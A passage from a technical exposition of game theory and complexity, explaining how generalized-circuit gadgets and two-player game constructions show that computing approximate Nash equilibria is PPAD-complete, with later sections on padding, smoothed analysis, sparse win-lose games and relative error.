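3. It converts the resulting colour into a displacement, adds the displacement to the point, and copies the result back to the players that hold x, y and z.

The last step feeds the circuit's output back into its input. In any solution, each coordinate must then equal itself plus its displacement, so the displacement must be almost zero. If every gate worked perfectly, the point would be a fixed point of the function.

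### Comparison near a tie

When the inputs to the comparison gate differ by at most ε, it may output anything, including a value halfway between true and false. Daskalakis and colleagues call such a gate brittle, and they show that a non-brittle comparison gate cannot exist, even when every gate is exact. Suppose a gate always output 0 on a tie. Use it to compare a value a with 1, so that the output d is 1 if a is below 1 and 0 if a equals 1, and copy d back into a. If a is 1, then d is 0, so a must be 0. If a is below 1, then d is 1, so a must be 1. The network therefore has no solution and would correspond to a game without an equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. With the brittle gate, a = d = 1 is a solution, because the inputs are tied and the gate may output 1.

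A point very close to the border between two cubelets therefore produces unreliable bits. The logic gates turn these into unreliable colours, which can combine to create a false solution. Suppose both cubelets at the border have colour 1. The function should push x up, so there is no fixed point nearby, but the unreliable outputs could include a downward push that cancels the upward one. The equilibrium would then give no information about the ends of paths.

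### Averaging over nearby points

Daskalakis and colleagues fix this by repeating the calculation at many points close to (x, y, z) and averaging the displacements. They shift each coordinate by −20 to 20 steps of size α, which gives 41³ = 68,921 points. The cluster is much smaller than a cubelet, so at most one border crosses it in each coordinate. The spacing between points is much larger than ε, so at most one of the 41 shifts in each coordinate lands too close to the border to read. At most 3 × 41² = 5,043 points are therefore unreliable, and at least 63,878 are read correctly.

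Suppose one of the four colours is missing among the reliable points. If it is colour 1, nothing pushes x up to offset colour 0, which pushes x down, so only a small share of the points can have colour 0. Most points then have colour 2 or 3, and at least one of those colours pushes its own coordinate up with little to oppose it. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, whichever colour is missing, the reliable displacements add up in some coordinate to at least one fifth as many steps of size α as there are reliable points, or about 12,776 steps. The unreliable points can cancel at most 5,043 of these, so the loop cannot close if a colour is missing. Every solution must therefore have all four colours among the reliable points, and the cubelets around the point share a panchromatic corner.

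Near the faces of the cube the argument changes slightly, because sums and differences can reach the limits 0 and 1. The boundary colours rule out solutions there. Next to the face x = 0, for example, the reliable points lie in cubelets that touch the face. These cubelets never have all four colours, so the leftover push is again too large to cancel.

This construction requires a very small ε. The network must locate the point to within a cubelet of width $2^{-b}$, and the points in the cluster must be much closer together than the width of a cubelet but much further apart than the gates' errors. Daskalakis and colleagues set ε to $2^{-4b}$, which is about $10^{-120}$ when b = 100. At this ε, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε takes time exponential in b, so the construction does not show whether an FPTAS exists.

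### From four players to two

Daskalakis and colleagues published the proof for four players in a report dated 27 September 2005 and presented it at a conference in Seattle the following May. They built the network with one player per node, then merged the players into four. In the 1970s V. Bubelis had already shown that three-player games are as hard as games with any number of players, but his result attracted little attention at the time. A proof for three players followed within two months of the four-player report. *Three-Player Games Are Hard* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2005) is dated 17 November, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng independently found a different proof.

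The two-player case seemed easier, because zero-sum games are easy to solve and an equilibrium can always be written down exactly. The technique for merging players also did not appear to work with only two. Daskalakis and colleagues recall that papers leading up to theirs had conjectured a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games. Chen and Deng (2005), in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, proved instead that the problem is PPAD-complete. They reduced the three-dimensional colouring problem directly to a two-player game, without the intermediate game with many players. In their journal version, Daskalakis and colleagues show that a modest change to their construction gives the same result.

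These proofs all start from grids with exponentially fine cells, so they apply only to exponentially small errors. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng removed this restriction in *Computing Nash Equilibria* (February 2006).

### Many short dimensions

On a coarser grid in three dimensions, the problem would be easy. With 10 bits per coordinate, the grid has only about a billion cubelets, and a computer can check them all. The number of cells must be exponential for the problem to be hard, but the cells need not be small. A grid with eight points along each side has $8^d$ points in $d$ dimensions, and each coordinate takes three bits to read.

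Chen and colleagues prove that the colouring problem on this grid is still PPAD-complete. They start with a two-dimensional grid with long sides and repeatedly fold a long side into two shorter ones. For example, a side of 14 points fits into an 8 by 7 rectangle as three parallel runs joined at alternate ends. Each fold adds a dimension and a colour. Along its whole length, the folded grid has the new colour on one side and colour 0 on the other. A place where all colours meet must touch the new colour, and the remaining colours come from the folded grid, so they identify a solution in the grid before folding.

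When the folded grid has sides of length 8, each fold roughly halves the long side. Folding a padded two-dimensional grid with 100 bits per coordinate produces a grid with 367 dimensions, each of length 8.

In a high dimension d, a unit cube has too many corners to inspect ($2^d$), so Chen and colleagues ask instead for a panchromatic simplex, a set of d + 1 corners of one unit cube with d + 1 different colours. Averaging over a cluster also becomes impossible, since 41 shifts in each of 367 coordinates would give nearly $10^{592}$ points.

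Their replacement is a straight line of d³ sample points, each obtained from the one before by adding 1/K to every coordinate, in units of the grid spacing. K exceeds $d^6$, so the whole line is much shorter than one grid step. Each coordinate crosses at most one whole number along the way, which has two consequences:

- At most one sample point per coordinate comes too close to a whole number to be read, so at most d of the d³ points are unreliable.
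- Rounding the sample points down to grid points gives at most d + 1 different results, all corners of the same unit cube. If the reliable points show all d + 1 colours, the corresponding corners are a panchromatic simplex.

For d = 367 there are about 49 million sample points, and at most 367 are unreliable. If a colour were missing, some coordinate would have an excess of at least d²/2 − 1 (about 67,000) pushes in one direction, which 367 unreliable points cannot offset.

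The limits 0 and 1/K need care here too. If a coordinate of the sample points rounds to zero, colour 0 cannot appear, so no colour pushes down and some other colour must push its coordinate up. That coordinate must rise unless it is already at the upper limit. It cannot be at the upper limit, because the boundary colouring never gives a grid point with a zero coordinate a colour that pushes up one of its nonzero coordinates.

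| | Daskalakis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 3 | d, growing with the problem |
| Length of each side | $2^b$ | 8 |
| Bits read per coordinate | b | 3 |
| Sample points | 68,921 | d³ |
| Unreliable points, at most | 5,043 | d |
| Error allowed at each gate | $2^{-4b}$ | $1/K^3$ |

The number of nodes K is less than 64 times the sixth power of the colouring circuit's size. A colouring circuit of size 1,000 leads to about $10^{18}$ nodes, most of which no gate uses, but K and K³ are still polynomial in the circuit's size. Finding a $1/K^3$-approximate solution of a generalized circuit with K nodes is therefore PPAD-hard, so an algorithm that found an ε-approximate solution in time polynomial in K and 1/ε would solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

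## From the circuit to a two-player game

Finding a $1/K^3$-approximate solution of a generalized circuit with K nodes is PPAD-hard. To extend this hardness to games, Chen and colleagues build a two-player game whose equilibria give solutions to the circuit. Each node gets two rows and two columns, so each player has N = 2K actions. Large payoffs force both players to spread their probability almost evenly over the nodes. Small added payoffs control how the row player divides its probability between a node's two rows, and this division represents the node's value.

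### Spreading probability evenly over the nodes

The construction starts from a version of matching pennies with K pairs of actions. If both players choose an action from the same pair, the column player pays the row player M = 2K³. Otherwise, both players get zero. The payoffs don't depend on which of the two actions in a pair a player uses.

In every equilibrium of this game, each player puts a total probability of exactly 1/K on each pair. If the row player favoured one pair, the column player would avoid it, and the row player would then earn nothing there.

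The gates will change some entries by adding payoffs between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the totals then stay within 1/K³ of 1/K, even in an equilibrium that is only 1-well-supported:

1. Suppose the column player never uses pair v. It must put at least 1/K on some other pair, and the rows of that pair earn at least M/K = 2K². The rows of v earn at most 1, so the row player never uses v either.
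2. Suppose the row player puts more on pair v than on pair w, by more than 1/K³. The columns of v then lose over M/K³ = 2 more than the columns of w, and the added payoffs can make up at most 1 of this. The column player therefore never uses v, and by step 1 neither does the row player. But v was supposed to have more probability than w, which is a contradiction.
3. The row player's totals therefore differ from each other by at most 1/K³. They average 1/K, so each lies within 1/K³ of it.
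4. If the column player put more on v than on w by over 1/K³, the rows of w would earn over 1 less than the rows of v. The row player would then never use w, contradicting step 3.

With K = 10, each player has 20 actions, M is 2,000 and every pair has a total between 0.099 and 0.101. This part of the construction tolerates an error of 1, a thousand times the 0.001 that the gates can tolerate.

### Storing a number in a pair

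A node's value is the probability that the row player puts on the first row of the node's pair. The second row gets the rest of the pair's total probability, which is about 1/K. With K = 10, the row player represents the value 0.03 by playing the first row with probability 0.03 and the second with probability about 0.07. Values can therefore range from 0 to about 1/K, as the circuit requires.

The large payoffs do not affect this division. Both rows of a pair earn the same large payoff against any column, so it cancels when the row player compares them. The same is true of the two columns of a pair. Payoffs of at most 1 can therefore determine the split, even though the stakes between pairs are 2K³.

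A gate adds payoffs for the row player only in the two rows of the gate's output node, and for the column player only in that node's two columns. Each node is the output of at most one gate, so the payoffs added by different gates never overlap. No entry rises by more than 1, and the argument for even spreading still applies.

### The sum gate

Let a and b be the values of the two input nodes and c the value of the output node. The column player puts probabilities $y_1$ and $y_2$ on the two columns of the output pair. The gate adds five payoffs of 1:

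| Action in the output pair | Earns an extra 1 when the opponent plays | Expected extra payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First row | the first column of the output pair | $y_1$ |
| Second row | the second column of the output pair | $y_2$ |
| First column | the first row of either input | a + b |
| Second column | the first row of the output pair | c |

The row player gains by matching the column player's choice within the pair, and the column player compares a + b with c. The differences between the paired actions are

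$$\text{column 1} - \text{column 2} = a + b - c, \qquad \text{row 1} - \text{row 2} = y_1 - y_2.$$

Let ε = 1/K³ and take any ε-well-supported equilibrium.

Suppose c > a + b + ε. Then the first column's payoff is more than ε below the second's, so $y_1$ is 0 and $y_2$ equals the pair's total, which is at least 1/K − ε. The second row's payoff therefore exceeds the first's by far more than ε, so the row player never plays the first row and c is 0, which contradicts the assumption that c > a + b + ε.

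Now suppose c is less than a + b − ε. The column player uses only the first column, and the row player follows by using only the first row. The value c is then the pair's whole total, at least 1/K − ε. So c can fall short of a + b by more than ε only when it has already reached its upper limit. Together the two cases give

$$c = \min(a + b,\; 1/K) \pm \varepsilon.$$

With K = 10, a = 0.03 and b = 0.04, the output c must lie between 0.069 and 0.071. If c were 0.09, the second column's payoff would be 0.09 and the first's would be 0.07, so the column player would move to the second column. The row player would follow, and c would fall to 0. In an exact equilibrium, c is 0.07 and the column player splits its probability equally between the two columns, so neither player gains by moving. If instead a = 0.08 and b = 0.07, the first column always has the higher payoff, because c cannot reach 0.15.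 The output is then the pair's entire probability, which is 0.1 to within 0.001.

### The comparison gate

The comparison gate should output 1/K if a is below b and 0 if a is above b. The first column of the output pair earns 1 when the row player plays the first row of a, and the second column earns 1 when the row player plays the first row of b. The row player earns 1 for a mismatch: the first row against the second column, or the second row against the first column. Therefore

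$$\text{column 1} - \text{column 2} = a - b, \qquad \text{row 1} - \text{row 2} = y_2 - y_1.$$

If a is below b by more than ε, the column player uses only the second column. The first row then earns at least 1/K − ε and the second earns nothing extra, so the row player puts the pair's total probability on the first row, and the output is 1/K ± ε. If a is above b by more than ε, the column player uses only the first column, so the row player uses only the second row and the output is exactly 0.

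If a and b are more than ε apart, the output's error does not depend on their errors. Inaccurate inputs therefore still produce a clean true or false, which the rest of the circuit needs.

When a and b differ by at most ε, the column player may divide its probability between the two columns in any way. It can make either row better or both equal, so the output c can be anything from 0 to 1/K + ε. In the sum gate, c affects the column player's payoff, which pushes a wrong output back toward the correct value. The comparison gate lacks this correction because neither column's payoff depends on c. The averaging over sample points has to overcome the resulting brittleness.

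### All nine gates

The other gates have the same design. The column player compares two quantities, and the row player either matches or mismatches the column player's choice.

| Gate | First column pays | Second column pays | Row player earns 1 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant α | c | α | a mismatch |
| Scaling by α | αa | c | a match |
| Copy | a | c | a match |
| Sum | a + b | c | a match |
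| Difference | a | b + c | a match |
| Comparison | a | b | a mismatch |
| OR | a + b | 1/(2K) | a match |
| AND | a + b | 3/(2K) | a match |
| NOT | a | the rest of a's pair | a mismatch |

Two clean inputs sum to about 0, 1/K or 2/K. OR has to separate 0 from the other two sums, so its threshold is halfway between 0 and 1/K. AND has to separate 2/K from the other two, so its threshold is halfway between 1/K and 2/K.

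### A complete example

The loop from earlier has a NOT gate, which sets x to the opposite of y, and a copy gate, which sets y equal to x. With only the two nodes x and y, K = 2 and M = 16, so each player has four actions. Each cell shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | x, first | x, second | y, first | y, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, first | 16, −16 | 17, −16 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
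| x, second | 17, −16 | 16, −16 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| y, first | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 17, −16 | 16, −15 |
| y, second | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 16, −16 | 17, −16 |

In an exact equilibrium, the large payoffs make the probabilities in each pair sum to 1/2. If y were more than 1/4, the NOT gate would set x to 0, and the copy gate would then set y to 0. If y were less than 1/4, the NOT gate would set x to 1/2, and the copy gate would then set y to 1/2. Either way, this contradicts the assumption about y. So y must be 1/4, halfway between false and true, and the copy gate makes x equal to y. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose each of their four actions with probability 1/4.

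### Why two players are enough

The network that Daskalakis and colleagues built has players that hold the values and, for each arithmetic gate, an intermediate player that does the comparing. Merging these into a few players means dividing the nodes into groups and having one player act for each group. That player picks one node at a time, and a high-stakes game of matching pennies again keeps the probabilities of picking each node almost equal.

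Their original method allows two nodes in the same group only if neither affects the other and they do not both affect the same third node. The second condition is needed because an intermediate player's payoffs may depend on what several neighbours do together, and a merged player who picks one node at a time never reveals two nodes' actions at once. In a sum gate, the intermediate player responds to a, b and c, so these four nodes need four different groups. The general recipe uses ten players for networks in which every node has at most three neighbours.

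In the sum gate by Chen and colleagues, the column player earns 1 when the row player plays either the first row of a or the first row of b. These events can never happen together, so their probabilities add up to a + b. Multiplying a by b would require both events to happen together, but the circuit multiplies only by fixed numbers. The row player's strategy can therefore represent every value in the circuit, and the column player can make every comparison.

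Daskalakis and colleagues use the same idea to derive the two-player result from their own construction. They drop the gadget that multiplies two values, change the OR and AND gadgets so that payoffs are additive, and add a copying player after each logic or comparison gadget. The players then split into two groups, each player interacts only with players in the other group, and a single player can act for each group.

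The direct construction also makes it easier to reuse a value. A gate reads its inputs through payoffs in its own two columns, so one node can feed any number of gates. In a network where every player has at most three neighbours, a value used by many gates has to pass through a tree of copies, and each copy adds an error.

### The error account

The tolerance at each gate is ε = 1/K³ because the circuit adds displacements of size 1/K² to the node values, and the errors need to be smaller than these displacements by a factor of K.

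A circuit with K nodes has at most K gates, but this number does not affect the error each gate can add, because the well-supported condition applies to each gate separately. Errors do build up along a chain of arithmetic gates, so when the circuit reads a coordinate, it treats any value within 10ε of a border between grid cells as unreadable. This margin is wide enough to cover the error from the few gates involved.

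The game has N = 2K actions per player, so ε equals 8/N³. Its payoffs are too large, however. They run from about −2K³ to 2K³ instead of from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues bound every entry by N³, add N³ to it and divide by 2N³. This also divides the tolerance by 2N³:

$$\frac{8}{N^3} \cdot \frac{1}{2N^3} = \frac{4}{N^6}.$$

Any $4/N^6$-well-supported equilibrium of the rescaled game therefore gives a solution of the circuit. The bound of N³ is loose, because the entries in each player's table span only about N³/4. Using the actual range would improve the constant by a factor of about eight but leave the exponent at 6.

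The last step goes from well-supported equilibria to regret. The conversion turns a regret of δ²/8 into a well-supported error of δ, and with δ = 4/N⁶ this gives

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{4}{N^6}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{N^{12}}.$$

So this step doubles the exponent from 6 to 12. The weaker conversion in *Computing Nash Equilibria* loses another factor of n and would have given 2/N¹³.

| | Formula | K = 10 | K = 2⁶⁰ |
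|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per player | N = 2K | 20 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Tolerance at each gate | 8/N³ | 0.001 | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| Well-supported error after rescaling | 4/N⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| Regret | 2/N¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻²²¹ |

The last column is the earlier case of a colouring circuit of size 1,000.

### Is the doubling necessary?

The doubling comes from the general conversion, which has to work for every game. In this game, a direct argument about regret loses much less. We raise M to 4K³ and suppose that each player's regret, before rescaling, is at most $1/(8K^4)$. We again consider a sum gate whose output c exceeds a + b by more than 1/K³.

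1. The first column falls short of the second by more than 1/K³. The column player's regret is at most $1/(8K^4)$, so it can put at most 1/(8K) on the first column.
2. The pair's total is about 1/K, so most of it is on the second column. The first row therefore earns at least 1/(2K) less than the second.
3. The row player's regret is also at most $1/(8K^4)$, so it can put at most 1/(4K³) on the first row. But c was supposed to be more than 1/K³, which is a contradiction.

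The same argument covers the case where c is too small, the other gates and the even spreading. Rescaling now divides the regret by about 4K³, so a regret of $1/N^7$ is small enough, and the exponent rises from 6 to 7 rather than to 12.

The square disappears because no step has both a tiny payoff gap and a tiny permitted error. In step 1 the gap is tiny, but the column player's split may be off by as much as an eighth of the pair. In step 3 the row player's split must be accurate, but the gap is large by then. A factor of N remains because each pair holds only about 1/K of a player's probability, which reduces the effect of a mistake on total regret.

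### The theorem

Chen and colleagues had no reason to look for the smallest exponent, because if the problem is hard at one exponent, padding the game with useless actions shows that it is hard at any other.

**Theorem.** For every constant c > 0, finding an $n^{-c}$-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player and rational payoffs between 0 and 1 is PPAD-complete.

The Lemke–Howson path shows that the problem is in PPAD. The hardness proof uses the game above. Each of its payoff tables has 4K² entries, so a computer can write the game down in time polynomial in K. Given an equilibrium with regret at most 2/N¹², the computer applies the conversion, reads a solution of the circuit from the probabilities of the first rows, and uses that solution to find the end of a path.

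The theorem implies that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, as Chen and Deng had already shown. It also implies that two-player games have no FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. For example, an algorithm that took $(n/\varepsilon)^3$ steps would find an $n^{-12}$-approximate equilibrium in $n^{39}$ steps, which is polynomial in $n$.

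## Larger errors, random noise, simpler payoffs and relative error

The game built from a circuit is hard to solve at a regret of 2/n¹², which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a game with 20 actions per player. Practical applications don't need that much precision, so it matters whether allowing a larger error makes the problem easier.

### Padding a game with useless actions

Chen and colleagues reach larger errors by adding dummy actions to the game. This raises the number of actions per player from n to N, so the same regret is larger relative to 1/N than it was to 1/n. A player who picks a dummy always earns 0. A player who picks an original action earns 1 if the opponent picks a dummy, and the original payoff otherwise.

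If the original payoffs were all 0, the dummies would be as good as any other strategy, so we first adjust them. In each column, we add a constant to the row player's original payoffs so that the highest becomes 1. This raises every row's payoff by the same amount, so it changes nobody's regret. We do the same for the column player in each row. We then consider any pair of strategies in the padded game with regret at most δ.

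1. Every column contains a 1 for the row player in some original row. The expected payoffs of the n original rows therefore add up to at least 1, and the best of them is at least 1/n.
2. A dummy row earns 0, so it falls short of the best row by at least 1/n. The row player can therefore put a total probability of at most nδ on dummies. The same holds for the column player.
3. Drop the dummies and scale up the other probabilities. If the players had put probabilities a and b on their original actions, the regret in the original game is at most δ/(ab), which is almost the same as δ.

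Suppose we have a 20-action game and want to show hardness at an error of $N^{-4}$. We add dummy actions until the game has N = 20³ = 8,000 actions, then run a hypothetical fast algorithm, which returns a pair of strategies with regret at most 8,000⁻⁴, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Each player puts probability at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the 7,980 dummy actions. After we remove these actions, the regret is still about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, half of what the original game allows.

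For an error of $N^{-c}$, the padded game needs $N = n^{12/c}$ actions.

| Error to prove hard | Padded size | Padded size for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $N^{-6}$ | n² | 400 |
| $N^{-4}$ | n³ | 8,000 |
| $N^{-1}$ | n¹² | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| $N^{-0.1}$ | n¹²⁰ | 10¹⁵⁶ |

Each size is a fixed power of n, so the reduction takes polynomial time for every constant c above 0. It does not work for constant errors, or even for an error like 1/log N, for which N would have to be about 2 to the power n¹².

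Hardness at a single exponent is enough to rule out an FPTAS, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. It follows by padding that even a weaker algorithm, one that ran in polynomial time only for errors above $n^{-0.01}$, would solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. This result concerns very large games, though, since $n^{-0.01}$ doesn't fall to 0.1 until n reaches 10¹⁰⁰.

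This theorem does not rule out a PTAS. An algorithm taking $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps needs exponentially many at $\varepsilon = n^{-c}$, so it would not solve PPAD problems efficiently through the theorem's reduction. Chen and colleagues conjectured that a PTAS exists.

### Tiny errors and exact equilibria

At the other extreme, finding an equilibrium with exponentially small error is as hard as finding an exact one. Suppose an algorithm returns an ε-well-supported equilibrium in which the players use a set R of rows and a set C of columns. Among all pairs of strategies that use only actions in R and C, a linear program can find the pair that minimizes t, where every action in R and C must have an expected payoff within t of that player's best action. The program is linear because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities.

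The smallest t is a fraction, and the number of digits in its denominator is polynomial in the size of the payoff tables. This t is therefore either 0 or at least 1/D, for some D that we can compute in advance. The algorithm's answer shows that the smallest t is at most ε, so if ε is below 1/D, it must be 0 and the linear program returns an exact equilibrium.

In matching pennies, both players choosing heads with probability 0.6 is a 0.2-well-supported equilibrium that uses every action. The linear program turns this into the exact equilibrium, where both choose heads with probability 0.5. The program cannot correct a strategy that always picks an action with payoff 0 when the alternative always has payoff 0.01. The smallest t is then 0.01, so ε has to be below 0.01 to exclude this answer.

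Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, prove that for any two-player game and any δ, there is an ε with polynomially many digits such that every ε-approximate equilibrium lies within δ of an exact one. But some three-player games have a single equilibrium and a profile whose regret is as small as 1 over a doubly exponential number, yet which differs from that equilibrium by almost 1 in some probability. Approximating an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, and nobody knows whether that problem is in NP.

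For two players, padding and PPAD-completeness together make the whole range equivalent. An algorithm for error $n^{-0.01}$ would give an algorithm for exact equilibria, through a reduction that uses a Lemke–Howson path, a coloured grid and a circuit. Chen and colleagues also show that computing the leading digits of an exact equilibrium is as hard as computing all its digits. If we keep the first $P$ binary digits of each probability and rescale, the regret is at most $3n/2^P$. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $P = 20$, this is about 0.003. In general, $2\log_2 n$ digits give a regret of at most $3/n$, which is already hard to achieve.

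### Random noise in the payoffs

Perhaps the hard games are so contrived that a little random noise in the payoffs would make them easy. Linear programming has a similar precedent. The simplex algorithm takes exponential time on some specially built inputs but works well in practice, and Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2004 that a version of it takes expected polynomial time on any input after a little random noise is added. This approach is called smoothed analysis. For games, an adversary chooses the payoff tables, and then an independent random number between −σ and σ is added to each entry. The problem has polynomial smoothed complexity if some algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of the noisy game in expected time polynomial in n and 1/σ, whatever tables the adversary chose.

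Chen and colleagues showed that small noise doesn't help, by making precise an argument that Spielman and Teng had sketched. There had been some reason to expect that it would, because Bárány, Vempala and Vetta had found a polynomial-time method for games whose payoffs are entirely random. Noise changes every expected payoff by at most σ. If players use an exact equilibrium of the noisy game in the original game, a deviation's payoff may be σ higher than it was in the noisy game and the current strategy's payoff σ lower, so the regret is at most 2σ. With σ = 0.005, for example, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium of the original.

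We could therefore find an $n^{-c}$-approximate equilibrium by adding noise of size $n^{-c}/2$ and solving the noisy game. If any algorithm for two-player games, including Lemke–Howson, had polynomial smoothed complexity, this would take expected polynomial time, and randomized algorithms could solve every PPAD problem quickly.

The argument only works if σ shrinks as the game grows. Chen and colleagues conjectured that noise of constant size would make the problem easy. The first evidence against this conjecture came from *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, which shows that reaching a small constant regret takes quasi-polynomial time if End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time. By the 2σ argument, solving games with small constant noise takes at least that long. This approach can't give a stronger lower bound, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm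 for constant regret exists.

Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, got past this limit by using the fact that the algorithm has to solve the noisy game exactly. They start from a hard game with b actions per player and build a noisy game that is still hard:

- They replace each action by $b^{99}$ copies, so the new game has $b^{100}$ actions per player. The copies have the same payoffs, but each gets its own noise. If both players spread their probability evenly over m actions, the noise in the expected payoff is at most about $\sqrt{\log n / m}$, while the payoffs of the hard game come through at full strength.
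- This fails if the players concentrate on a few actions, which independent noise encourages. A game with independent random payoffs has an equilibrium without any randomizing about 63% of the time. So they also add a random zero-sum game, in which an unusually good outcome for one player is unusually bad for the other. Most of the proof consists of showing that this forces every equilibrium to spread out, even after the noise.

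Adding up the probabilities of the copies in such an equilibrium gives an approximate equilibrium of the hard game, with an error that shrinks like one over a power of b. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, for any noise distribution within some small constant of zero. The proof works even if the noise is polynomially larger than the payoffs of the hard game. Constant noise thus leaves the problem PPAD-hard, although a constant regret is reachable in quasi-polynomial time, so allowing constant noise and allowing constant regret affect the difficulty differently.

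The constant is small, and the theorem doesn't apply when the noise is much larger than the original payoffs, since the game is then close to a random one. Not every game near a hard game is hard. Boodaghians and colleagues point out that one can add the same tiny number λ to all of the row player's payoffs, with digits that encode an equilibrium. This doesn't change the equilibria, and an algorithm could read one from the payoffs. The theorem implies that random noise almost never produces such an easy game.

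### Payoffs of 0 and 1

Another possible source of difficulty is the payoffs themselves, which may be long fractions. In a win-lose game every payoff is 0 or 1. Abbott, Kane and Valiant showed that finding exact equilibria of these games is as hard as for general games. They relied on a small win-lose game, the generator, whose only equilibrium has probabilities proportional to powers of 2. With six actions per player, the probabilities are

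$$\tfrac{2}{9},\ \tfrac{2}{9},\ \tfrac{2}{9},\ \tfrac{1}{9},\ \tfrac{1}{9},\ \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

Suppose the column player uses these probabilities on six columns. A row with a 1 in two of the first three columns and in one of the last three earns 2/9 + 2/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Rows of 0s and 1s can earn any multiple of 1/9 from 0 to 1, and with 30 columns they can earn any multiple of 1/3069 in that range. The translation gives each column of the original game its own such block, so a row of 0s and 1s can replace a row of fractions.

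This depends on the column player using exactly the right proportions, which an approximate equilibrium doesn't guarantee. Chen, Teng and Valiant proved in *The Approximation Complexity of Win-Lose Games* that the translation tolerates small errors. An $\varepsilon/n^{25}$-well-supported equilibrium of the win-lose game gives an $\varepsilon$-well-supported equilibrium of the original. The factor of $n^{25}$ is large but polynomial, so finding approximate equilibria of win-lose games is PPAD-hard at inverse-polynomial error.

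### Tables that are nearly all zeros

The win-lose games from this translation can have many 1s in a single row. A game is k-sparse if each row and each column of both payoff tables has at most k nonzero entries. Chen and colleagues refined their gates to show that 10-sparse games with general payoffs are still hard. Proving hardness for games that are both sparse and win-lose took much longer, as Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues recount in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026).

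| Win-lose games | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2-sparse | polynomial time (2006) |
| log n-sparse | PPAD-hard at inverse-polynomial error (Liu and Sheng) |
| 3-sparse | PPAD-hard at inverse-polynomial error (Batziou and colleagues, 2026) |

So the boundary lies between two and three 1s. Each payoff table in a 3-sparse win-lose game with 1,000 actions per player has a million entries, of which at most 3,000 are 1s.

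The matching-pennies game that keeps the players spread evenly over the nodes was the main obstacle, because it uses payoffs of ±2K³. Batziou and colleagues replace it with extra actions and payoffs no larger than 8. For each pair of the opponent's actions, a player has one extra action that earns 8 against either action in the pair. In an exact equilibrium the player uses all the extra actions, so they must all have the same expected payoff, which requires the opponent to put equal probability on every pair. The remaining steps reduce the payoffs to 0 and 1 while keeping at most three nonzero entries in each row and column. Batziou and colleagues then extend the argument to inverse-polynomial errors.

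Sparse games become hard at a smaller error than general games do. If both players of a 3-sparse win-lose game choose all n actions with equal probability, no action has an expected payoff above 3/n, so the regret is at most 3/n. For large n, this is below any constant error and also below $n^{-0.5}$, so both are trivial to achieve. Padding can't extend the hardness to larger errors, because it fills whole blocks of the payoff tables with 1s and the game is no longer sparse.

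### Relative error

So far, ε has measured error as a fraction of the range of payoffs. Relative error instead measures a player's shortfall as a fraction of the best payoff available to that player. In a relative ε-well-supported equilibrium, every action a player uses pays within a fraction ε of the best action's payoff. If the best action pays 0.001, a relative error of 0.5 allows only actions that pay at least 0.0005, while an additive error of 0.5 allows almost any action.

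Relative error doesn't depend on the unit of payoff, so the payoff tables don't need rescaling first, but it does depend on where zero is. *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, 2013) compares a poker player who expects to win $1 million and could win $1.1 million with one who expects to lose $100,000 and could break even. Both could gain $100,000 by switching strategies. The relative shortfall is about 9% for the first player and infinite for the second, whose best payoff is zero. Whether absolute or relative error is the better measure depends on whether we think the two players have the same incentive to switch.

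With payoffs between −1 and 1, a relative error of ε is also an additive error of at most ε, so relative error is at least as hard to achieve, and the hardness at inverse-polynomial errors carries over. Daskalakis proved the much stronger result that, for these payoffs, finding a relative ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1. At ε = 0.99, for example, it is hard to find strategies whose actions all earn at least 1% of the best payoff.

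The matching-pennies construction can't prove this. With K = 10 nodes, the large payoffs give every row about 200, so a relative error of 1% would hide differences of up to 2, and the gates add at most 1 to any payoff. Daskalakis uses threats instead. A player who neglects some of the nodes faces a large punishment from the other player, but the punishments nearly cancel when both spread their probability evenly, so the gates' payoffs matter again. The gates also need to be more accurate than a constant error would normally allow. Each one therefore has a feedback loop that measures how far its output is from the correct value, amplifies the difference and pushes the output back toward that value.

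This result is compatible with the algorithm that finds equilibria with a constant additive error in quasi-polynomial time, because a constant relative error can require a much smaller additive error. If the algorithm also achieved a constant relative error in quasi-polynomial time, every PPAD problem would have a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. In the hard games, positive and negative payoffs cancel, so the best action's payoff may be very small compared with the range of the tables. For additive error ε, the algorithm's exponent grows like (log n)/ε². If the best payoff is around 1/n, the additive error has to be around ε/n, and the exponent becomes about n² (log n)/ε², which makes the algorithm slower than trying every possible set of actions.

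The algorithm also relies on the existence of approximate equilibria that use only about log n actions. Without any assumption about PPAD, Daskalakis constructs games in which every relative ε-well-supported equilibrium uses at least a fixed fraction of all the actions.

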